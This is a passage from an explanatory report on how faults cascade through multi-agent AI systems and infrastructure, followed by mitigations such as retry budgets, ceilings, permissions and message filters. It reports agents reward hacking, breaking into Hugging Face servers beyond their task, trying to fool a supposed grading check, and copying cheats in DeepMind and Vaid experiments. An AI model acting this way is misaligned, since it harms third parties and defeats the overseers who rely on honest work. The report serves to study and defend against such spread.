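In the experiments above, researchers mostly planted false statements. Agents can also pick up harmful behaviour from one another, such as cheating on a task, and the harm grows with each agent that adopts it. Whether the behaviour has spread between agents is hard to tell, because many agents can cheat without influencing one another.

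Suppose 1,000 agents work on separate tasks, and 100 of them have tasks they cannot finish honestly. These 100 look for a way around the rules and find a message board, and 90 of them (90%) cheat. Of the other 900, only 18 (2%) cheat. The board may have made no difference, because the 90 might have cheated anyway. This would be selection, where agents that were already likely to misbehave end up in the same place. In contagion, an agent misbehaves because it has seen another agent do so. To separate the two, a researcher has to choose at random which agents see the board, so that nothing else differs between the groups. Dobson's outage records had a similar weakness when several lines failed in the same storm.

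### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

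In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave one another messages in a shared service that supplied software packages. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloading four private code repositories. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had identified.

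About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. More agents began to leave notes. |
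| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's responders to the run and its message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4 July | The agents' traffic made the package service unavailable. |
| 5–6 July | Responders discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and built a new one, which erased the board. |
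| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents started new message boards. Three hours after the first message on the main one, 53 agents had posted. |
| 10 July | An agent found leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them. |
| 11 July | The attack began, and most agents on the board joined it. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. |
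| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out those that remained. |
| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began to stop the tests at 17:37. |

Twenty-two days passed between the June alert and the stop. The responders in June had already connected the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, so they had most of the facts, but they lacked a reason to think that agents exchanging notes could become dangerous. OpenAI writes that during the July rebuild, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of these exchanges. It concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and has since changed its rules on when an alarm must pause a run.

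Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but agents were writing to one another again within a day of the first new runs. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. The model had therefore probably learned the behaviour during training, so rebuilding the service could not remove it.

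The attack shrank before anyone at OpenAI tried to stop it. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process, which they could not identify, ended the runs on 12 July, because so many agents stopped together and none had written about running out of budget. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. If the runs had continued, only the victim's own defences would have limited the attack.

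Activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, and staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day. Some of this activity came from agents running on a different internal model. They had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need to exchange messages with the earlier agents, most of which had stopped running a week before. A fault can evidently pass between runs, and between models, through what an earlier run leaves behind.

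### What fed the growth

The initiating fault was an impossible task. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a task from this group as one of the other 700. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

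Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking that OpenAI allowed an agent. This is poor evidence that longer reasoning makes an agent easier to influence, because an agent that can think for longer also has more time to use up the honest approaches and come across the board.

The agents then kept going because of a false belief. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out the answers to their tasks and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI was running no such check. Much of what the agents did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about this supposed check or to fool it. The agent that had started the board passed the belief on in its notes to a successor with a much larger budget, which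 then organised hundreds of other agents. As with the outdated notice in Xie and colleagues' experiments, no agent on the board had a second source. An agent could test the belief only by submitting an answer, which ended its run.

The board also helped the harm to grow, because the agents' responses to each discovery produced further discoveries. On 11 July one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. With more agents trying, one managed to run its own code on a server that afternoon, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines.

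Agents organised the work as well as sharing it. The successor agent issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point taken on work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, so an agent's interest in its own score did not reliably stop it from taking risks.

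### How much of this was contagion?

The most quoted figure from the incident is that over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that these 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. In total, 1,200 agents used the board at some point, and 700 joined the attack. If more than 480 of the attackers were among the 533, roughly 220 came from the other 670 or so, which is about a third of that group. Many of the other two-thirds may have stopped running before the attack or arrived after it had faded. The 1,200 were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

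Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, makes the case for selection in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which came out the same day as the two reports and draws on neither. He argues that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. Such an agent might be easily influenced, because the messages justified what it was already doing. He says it is "not yet clear" how strongly the behaviour spread. The 93% figure in OpenAI's report supports his argument, since it shows how strongly the board drew agents with tasks no model had solved.

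The growth in numbers is also weak evidence of contagion, because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have made the board busier even if no agent had persuaded another.

But selection has trouble explaining the timing. The 533 agents were already on the board, with the same tasks as before, when participation rose from about 20% to over 90% in a matter of hours. Something they read that day changed what they did. They seem to have learned mainly of an opportunity. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

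- 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it.
- 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help their peers.

So most of these agents had their own motive and got the means from the board. A few treated the other agents' behaviour as a reason in itself. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

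Agents could also arrive at similar ideas independently. In May, an agent in a training run used a leaked Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file after its other searches had failed. Anderson warns that copies of one model may all misbehave in response to the same feature of a shared environment, without exchanging any messages. Counting the misbehaving agents would not distinguish this from behaviour that had spread between them.

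The most likely explanation is that selection determined which agents were on the board and how willing they were to cheat, while contagion led so many of them to attack Hugging Face on the same day. Without the board, probably far fewer would have done so, though the exact number is unknown, because many relied on methods that others had worked out.

Agents occasionally restrained one another too. One agent asked on the board whether to e-mail the owner of a private dataset for access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But Wijk and colleagues found only one agent that refused outright to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

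Wijk and colleagues' evidence is unusually complete but somewhat hard to check. They could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. But they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified in small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication, though the researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

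### A false proof in a shared library

Agents at OpenAI had to find the board before it could influence them. In a study at Google DeepMind, every agent had access to the shared channels from the start, so there was no selection in which agents got access. The researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to study cheating.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the main run. The researchers gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a bulletin board, direct messages and a library, to which the system automatically added every proof that passed. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any submission that got around the checks would be rejected. Once one agent's proof was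 accepted, that problem was closed to all the others.

In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the grading program that let false proofs pass. The system put these proofs in the library, where other agents went to study good technique, and those agents learned the trick. Within 27 minutes, the agents had used it to get passing grades on all 34 remaining problems.

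The researchers sorted the agents by how they had reacted:

| Reaction | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rules | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated. The objectors were in the majority but could not change the outcome, because a single false proof closed a problem for good. The objectors posted warnings, wrote to other agents, staged a boycott and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats. Their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over.

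The five agents that changed their minds are the best evidence of contagion in this study, because they had at first refused to cheat. One of them saw that others had gone unpunished and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". But competition for problems also put pressure on these agents, since an honest agent had fewer left to work on every minute. A fairer test would have let several agents solve the same problem.

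The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. It does not mention a run without the library, which would show how many agents find the flaw on their own. The DeepMind researchers argue against simply cutting communication, because the agents that uncovered the fraud found it by reading the same library.

Anderson suggests that nobody tried to stop the Hugging Face attack because the agents on the board were mostly there to cheat. When DeepMind gave the channels to every agent, about a quarter objected, which is what we would expect if Anderson is right. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two groups ran on different models with different training.

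### Choosing at random who sees a cheat

Experiments by Sumer Vaid at Harvard Business School come closest to separating contagion from selection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid recorded each experiment's design, sample size and predictions before running it, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

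Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task had to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

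In the best-known result, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. These figures appear to come from teams of live agents, where what an agent saw depended on what its teammates had done. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will see more cheating and will also be more likely to cheat regardless of what they see. Some of the gap between 94% and 4% may therefore be due to differences between the problems rather than the effect of seeing a teammate cheat.

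In other experiments, Vaid prepared the file in advance and decided what each agent would find in it. One of them varied the number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents in each row ran on the same model and worked under the same rules, so the increase from left to right is contagion. It is large for all three models, but for GPT-5.6 Luna it is 52 percentage points rather than 90, because many of its agents cheated even with nothing to copy. Another experiment shows that the instructions can cause this. When one sentence in them stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated.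 A team that attributed all the cheating to contagion would have missed this cause.

We can use these increases to estimate λ, here the average number of further cheats that each cheat causes. If *m* agents that have not yet seen a cheat read each submission, one accepted cheat by GPT-5.6 Luna leads to about 0.52*m* extra cheats, so λ passes 1 with two readers. For GPT-5.6 Terra, whose increase is 41 points, λ passes 1 with three. If a whole team reads a shared file, λ would be far above 1 with either model.

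Every agent in these experiments had a task it could not complete honestly, as most of the agents on OpenAI's board seem to have had. The kind of selection Anderson describes would bring such agents together, and Vaid found that they still influenced one another strongly. The experiments can't show how agents with solvable tasks would react to the same file. Agents were also allowed to stop by sending an ABORT message, but many ignored this option once they had seen a cheat succeed. The option is probably still worth providing, but it does not prevent contagion by itself.

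### Permission, method and warnings

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the system tolerates cheating and by showing how to cheat. Vaid tested the effect of apparent tolerance by showing agents identical code with different labels. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. With an added one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did. Withdrawing permission reduced copying, but most agents still copied the cheat.

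In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat was useful to agents trying to pass it. A reviewer can therefore reject almost every cheat and still not stop cheating from spreading if other agents can read the rejected code. Deleting rejected cheats from the file seems the obvious remedy, but Vaid did not test it.

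Agents also copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, compared with 11 of 84 for cheats written by the experimenters. Testing a system with a handmade example of bad behaviour may therefore make its agents look safer than they are.

Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment, an honest agent posted a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After reading it, 20% of agents cheated if the file showed a cheat with no label, but 82% did if the file marked the cheat as accepted. In a further experiment with unlabelled submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. This helps to explain why the objectors at DeepMind achieved so little, since the grader had already accepted the false proofs when they spoke up. A note placed in the file above an honest agent's code, rather than in the chat, had almost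 no effect.

An agent that had cheated once was more likely to cheat again. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's file was empty. The figure was 32% for agents whose first file had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation. Agents at OpenAI left working tools and keys for their successors, which may be why starting afresh helped less there.

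### Spread through a network, and the models that resisted

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The submissions had no labels. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents could not choose their neighbours, so those inclined to cheat could not seek one another out as they could at OpenAI.

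In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on one programming problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. This gain of about 1.4 per round is well below the λ of about 3 expected for accepted cheats with six readers. The missing labels, the planted honest agents and the overlap between neighbours probably account for much of the difference. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

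The network result is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the planted cheater had at most six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 live agents in its network, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round had not seen its code. Vaid then found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, whereas none did with an empty file. Agents can apparently start cheating because they see honesty fail, even with no cheat to copy. Second, no agent cheated on another programming problem, in 3,055 submissions, although each network again had a planted cheater. The 2% cheating rate for agents without a cheating neighbour probably includes these agents, and if so, the rate on the first problem alone was higher. The evidence for spread through networks therefore comes from a single problem, while the experiments with prepared files used a dozen or more.

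Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so its λ was zero under these conditions. This does not settle which developer's models are safer. As Vaid notes, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The study also found that agents built on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat.

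Hu and colleagues describe another feedback loop, which Vaid's design leaves out. A system that sends work to whichever agents score best can favour the ones that cheat. Each cheat then brings the agent more tasks and gives other agents more chances to copy it.

There is some evidence on the other side. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) on ideas that spread themselves from agent to agent, which found the risk easy to reduce for now. Anderson adds that this may partly reflect how hard it is to invent an idea that spreads as well as a real one. Vaid's evidence is also narrow in places. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. (Vaid also owns part of a start-up that simulates organisations with groups of agents.)

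A company can run the same kind of check on its own agents in an isolated copy of the system. It needs a harmful action that the agents could take there and a record of another agent taking it, preferably a record that an agent produced. It then gives this record to a random half of a set of fresh agents and an empty record to the other half. The difference in how often the two halves take the action measures contagion. Repeating the test with the action marked as rejected is useful because many companies will assume that a rejection is enough to stop the behaviour from spreading.

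OpenAI could run this experiment for the Hugging Face incident by rerunning ExploitGym in a sealed environment and giving half of the agents a saved copy of the board. But it has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it. For now, the experiment could cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about one in twenty attackers.

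## Limiting in advance how far a fault can travel

Designers can limit a cascade before any fault occurs by restricting what the system can do in response to one. Some limits lower the loop gain, so each trip round a loop adds less harm. Others lower the fault's reach, so it touches fewer parts, or slow its spread, so people have time to step in. A limit of the wrong kind may do nothing. For example, lowering the loop gain would not have helped the one-way chain of agents in Xie and colleagues' experiment, because 92% of its agents ended up with the error without any loop.

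| Limit | What it does | What it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Leaves room for the load of a failed part | Loop gain |
| Load shedding | Cuts off some customers or rejects some requests | Loop gain |
| Islands and cells | Divide the system into parts that can run alone | Reach |
| Retry budget | Caps retries as a share of new requests | Loop gain |
| Growing, randomised delays | Spread retries over time | Speed |
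| Staged release | Sends a change to a few machines first | Speed, and reach if someone halts it in time |
| Ceilings on spending, steps or calls | Refuse further actions past a set number | Speed if set per hour, reach if set per task |
| Narrow permissions | Give an agent only the access its task needs | Reach |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Makes the agent wait for a person | Speed, and loop gain if the person catches errors |
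| A different model as checker, or a message filter | Stops some errors between agents | Loop gain |

### Room for one failure

Grid operators plan by the N-1 rule, which says that a grid with N components must be able to lose any one of them without further failures. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 megawatts, together carry 180. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their rating. If the three together carry 240, each is at 80% of its rating, but losing one puts 120 on each of the others and overloads both. The rule therefore limits these three lines to 200 megawatts in total, two-thirds of their combined rating.

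The rule covers only one loss, after which operators have to move or cut load until the grid could survive another. In Ohio in 2003 they had 26 minutes after the first line failed and 10 after the second, but their alarms had failed and they did not know they needed to act. Planning for several losses at once quickly becomes impractical, because a grid of 200 lines has 200 single failures to check, 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million triples. The outage records that Dobson and Carreras analysed seem consistent with grids built to survive one loss but not several, since λ was only 0.18 after the initial outages and rose to about 0.75 later in the cascade.

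*Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) simulates two policies for upgrading a grid whose load keeps growing. The N-1 policy strengthens any line that would overload after one of the ten most severe single failures. The other policy waits for a blackout and then strengthens the lines that failed in it. After thousands of simulated cascades, lines under the N-1 policy were about 41% less loaded on average, and the grid had about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it delivered. It had fewer small blackouts, but large ones were almost as likely as under the other policy.

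That is a small benefit for four times the capacity. Ren and colleagues suggest that the N-1 policy strengthened the grid unevenly, with some lines running at 10% of their limit and others at 95%. Their simulation covers only overloads and applies each policy alone, whereas real utilities use both. Even so, the results suggest that a system can pass every single-failure test and still be vulnerable to a large cascade.

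### Cutting load and cutting links

When generation falls short of demand, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. Relays can detect this drop and disconnect customers in steps. Suppose a grid with 10,000 megawatts of demand loses a power station and can supply only 9,200. When the frequency falls to a preset level, the relays disconnect 500 megawatts of demand. The frequency keeps falling, but more slowly, until it reaches the next preset level and the relays disconnect another 500. Supply now exceeds the remaining demand, so the frequency recovers, and disconnecting a tenth of the original demand has kept the power on for the other customers.

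Automatic disconnection works only if the signal that triggers it suits the fault. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, relays cut off customers as designed while generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) recommends modernising these schemes to handle fast changes in voltage.

Splitting a grid into islands limits how far a blackout can spread. When the lines from Spain to France and Morocco opened, the blackout stopped there. It very briefly affected a small area of France near the border, and ENTSO-E found no disturbance in the rest of Europe. Spain and Portugal still lost power, because an island has to match its own supply and demand. Planners who choose in advance where a grid should split therefore look for lines that leave enough generation on each side, and add load shedding for any side that would still fall short.

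### Budgets and delays for retries

In the earlier example, a database that could answer 1,000 requests a second was receiving 600. After a five-second stop it could not recover, because callers then tried every request four times. A retry budget prevents this by limiting retries to, say, 10% of new requests. Each new request adds a tenth of a retry to the caller's allowance, which is capped at a few retries so that the caller can't build up a large number overnight and send them all in the morning.

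With this budget the database receives at most 660 attempts a second. After the same five-second stop, about 3,240 attempts are waiting instead of 8,400, and the database clears them in about nine seconds. It can recover from any temporary stop as long as demand stays below about 909 requests a second (1,000/1.1), up from 250. Three layers that each have a 10% budget multiply the load by at most 1.1³ ≈ 1.33, so the limit is about 750 requests a second, compared with about 15 without budgets.

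Limiting retries means that more requests fail during moderate trouble. If 30% of attempts fail, allowing three retries for every request would leave fewer than one request in a hundred unanswered. A budget that limits retries to 10% of requests would leave 23 in a hundred unanswered, because only ten of the 30 failed requests get a second attempt and seven of those succeed.

With growing delays, a caller waits one second before its first retry, then two, then four. In the same example, a stop of one and a half seconds would trap the database if callers retried immediately. With the delays, the database recovers, but only just, because the retries arrive after it has worked through part of the queue. A five-second stop still traps it, because callers still end up trying each request four times, and the load climbs more slowly to the same 2,400 attempts a second.

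The delays should also be random. If 3,000 callers lose their connection at the same moment and all wait one second, they retry together and most get their answers too late. If each waits a random time of up to ten seconds, they add about 300 requests a second to the usual 600, and the database can handle that total.

### Cells and staged release

A large service can divide its customers among separate cells, each with its own servers and database. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays in one cell reaches 5% of customers. But the cells usually receive their software from the same place, so a bad update can reach all of them at once.

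On 19 July 2024, an update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The update was a small data file that CrowdStrike's program used to recognise attacks. The program ran so deep inside Windows that when it failed to read the file correctly, the whole computer crashed, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within hours, but by then the affected machines often could not stay on long enough to download a correction, and people had to repair many of them by hand.

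These machines all failed without a feedback loop because they ran the same program and received the same file. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the program, but it sent data files to everyone at once, presumably because protection against a new attack is most useful on the first day. The company later said it would release these files in stages too.

Suppose a company has a million machines and updates 1,000 of them first, then 10,000, then the rest, with a pause after each stage. A fault that crashes every updated machine would stop at 0.1% of them. If the fault crashes only one machine in 1,000, the first stage has a 63% chance of producing at least one crash, and the second would produce about ten. Staging protects much less against a fault that takes longer than the pause to appear. Old and new versions also run side by side during the rollout, which contributed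 to Knight Capital's losses in 2012, so engineers have to test that combination too.

The same method suits a new model or a changed instruction for a large group of agents, because a mistake in either would otherwise reach all of them at once.

### Setting a ceiling for an agent

A ceiling limits the harm from an agent without anyone having to predict what will go wrong. For example, an online shop might have an agent that pays out $800 in refunds in a normal hour and paid $2,400 in the busiest hour of the past year. The shop could bear a loss of $10,000 from a single fault, and someone might need two hours to notice a problem and stop the agent.

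1. The ceiling has to be above $2,400 an hour, or it would block proper refunds on a busy day.
2. Two hours at the ceiling should cost no more than $10,000, which suggests $5,000 an hour.
3. If the allowance resets on the hour, a fault that begins at 9:59 and lasts until 11:59 can use up three allowances. The ceiling therefore has to be below $3,333.
4. The shop chooses $3,000. The most it can lose before someone steps in is $9,000.

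If refunds in the busiest hour had totaled $4,000, no hourly ceiling would have met both conditions. The shop would have had to respond faster, accept a larger loss or have a person review large refunds.

The ceiling must apply to the shop's account rather than to each agent, because five copies of the agent with separate ceilings could together lose $45,000. The payment system must also enforce the ceiling, because a limit without enforcement, like Knight Capital's $2 million one, gives no protection.

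When agents can start other agents, limits on each agent's steps and calls can still allow a large total. If every agent may take 50 steps and start three more agents, to a depth of five levels including the first agent, one task can use 121 agents and 6,050 steps. A shared budget avoids this because any steps or calls an agent gives its helpers come out of its own allowance.

A spending limit doesn't restrict actions that cost nothing, such as deleting a customer's records, so these need a separate limit on how many an agent may carry out.

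### Permissions and approval

The refund agent needs to read orders and send money back to the card that paid. If the payment system allows refunds only to that card, the agent can't send money to a stranger, even if it wrongly believes it should. An instruction gives weaker protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind told 100 agents not to cheat, and 14 cheated anyway. Permissions should also expire, since agents at OpenAI regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

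A designer can require a person's approval for irreversible actions. Reid and colleagues place such checkpoints in the harness, the software around a model that turns its output into actions, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to ask. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a careful check takes three minutes, checking every action would take ten hours. If only one action in 20 is irreversible, checking just those would take half an hour. A reviewer who faces the longer queue will probably start approving requests without reading them, so the approval step would slow the agent down without catching its mistakes.

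All these limits require someone with the authority to impose them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments where several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments with no central governance. A shop can cap its own agent's spending in all three, but it can cap the total activity of all the agents only in a system it governs alone. In a marketplace, it may need to assume that other companies' agents have no caps.

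### How often different models share errors

A designer can also have one model check another's work. How much this helps depends on how often the checker accepts a wrong claim. In the earlier example where each agent instructs three others, an error reached an average of 2.76 agents at the next level. To bring that below 1, a checker would have to stop at least 64% of the errors.

Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. Using a different model may help, but different models can make the same mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree only a third of the time. Models from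 the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Suppose one model checks another's answers, and each gets 10% of questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would be wrong on a tenth of the first model's mistakes and would give the same wrong answer on about 3% of them. But if both find the same questions hard, the checker might be wrong on half of the first model's mistakes and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It would then confirm 30% of the first model's errors, about nine times as many.

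In that study the models answered questions separately, and checking an existing answer may be easier or harder than producing one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies used models that are now old, so a company would do better to plant errors in its own tasks and count how many each candidate checker accepts. Models can differ greatly, as in Vaid's experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did.

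### Filtering the messages between agents

Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks every message before another agent can read it. Because it changes neither the agents nor who reads whom, a company could add it to an existing system. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims the filter has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass. Claims that contradict it do not.
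3. Most of the remaining claims are new, so the record can neither support nor contradict them. In the fastest mode, the filter passes them on with a label saying they are uncertain and leaves them out of the confirmed record. In the balanced mode, it verifies those from influential agents, such as a manager or a summariser. In the strict mode, it verifies all of them by searching a knowledge base and asking a language model to judge the evidence.
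4. If any claim in the message is false, the filter returns the whole message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, the filter removes any claim that is still false and sends the rest, with warnings on whatever remains uncertain.

Without the cap in the last step, an agent that kept repeating a false claim could delay the others indefinitely, and the filter would add a retry loop of its own.

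Xie and colleagues tested the filter against their planted claims, on teams built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph.

| Protection | Runs with no error in the final product | Runs with a usable, error-free product | Tokens per such product | Seconds per such product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
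| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

(A token is a short piece of text, and the number of tokens largely determines the cost of running a model.)

Xie and colleagues summarise this as preventing final infection in at least 89% of runs. That average includes plainly stated claims, which seldom got through anyway. When claims were presented as company policy or as a security warning, the fastest mode stopped about 86% on average. In the worst case, a claim presented as policy in LangGraph, it stopped 58.3%. Stricter checking raised that to about 85% but made no difference to security warnings in LangGraph, where all three modes stopped 76.7%.

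Two existing tools that the researchers adapted for comparison kept the error out of the final product in 79% and 76% of runs, but mostly by halting the work, so they produced a usable result in only 11% and 16%. Anyone comparing safeguards should ask for both rates.

Checking messages without blocking them barely helped. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but removed the step that holds messages back, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. These runs used almost five times as many tokens as unprotected ones.

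The filter's reliability depends on its verifier, a small model that compares claims with the record. The verifier was right 71% of the time and wrongly passed 2.3% of the claims that the record did not support. GPT-4o-mini was right more often, at 79%, but wrongly passed 20.5% of unsupported claims, so overall accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing a verifier. A larger version of the small model was right 83% of the time and wrongly passed none. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 52 claims, in which the 2.3% would be a single mistake, so the true error rates could be quite different.

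The researchers also built the knowledge base themselves. A company's records are less likely to contain the answer to every question its agents raise, and when they don't, a false claim goes through with a warning label. Confirming a false claim is worse, because the claim joins the confirmed record, and from then on the filter passes anything that follows from it and rejects true claims that contradict it. The filter would then amplify the error, so the record needs a way to withdraw a confirmed claim and everything that depends on it.

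### Isolation also removes help

Links between systems carry help as well as faults. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* with a sandpile model. Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall at random on the nodes of a network. A node that holds more than its capacity topples and passes a grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. They joined two such networks and varied the share of nodes in each that were linked to the other.

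Raising that share from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of one network by 70%, because the neighbour could absorb some of the load. Adding more links raised the chance again, because the neighbour's cascades spread across more easily and each link added capacity, which let more load build up before a cascade began. Small cascades were rarest when the networks were completely isolated from each other.

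The links that protected each network also made the largest joint cascades larger, so what is best for one network can be bad for the pair. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, recommends adding links to prevent large cascades in one network and removing them to prevent cascades that are large in both. A company that runs one cell and a regulator responsible for the whole system could therefore reasonably disagree about how many links to allow.

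The 7.5% figure is not a design value, because it comes from idealised networks and a model that passes load to the nearest neighbours. Hines and colleagues showed that electricity does not behave this way. The trade-off itself still seems likely to hold wherever neighbours share reserves.

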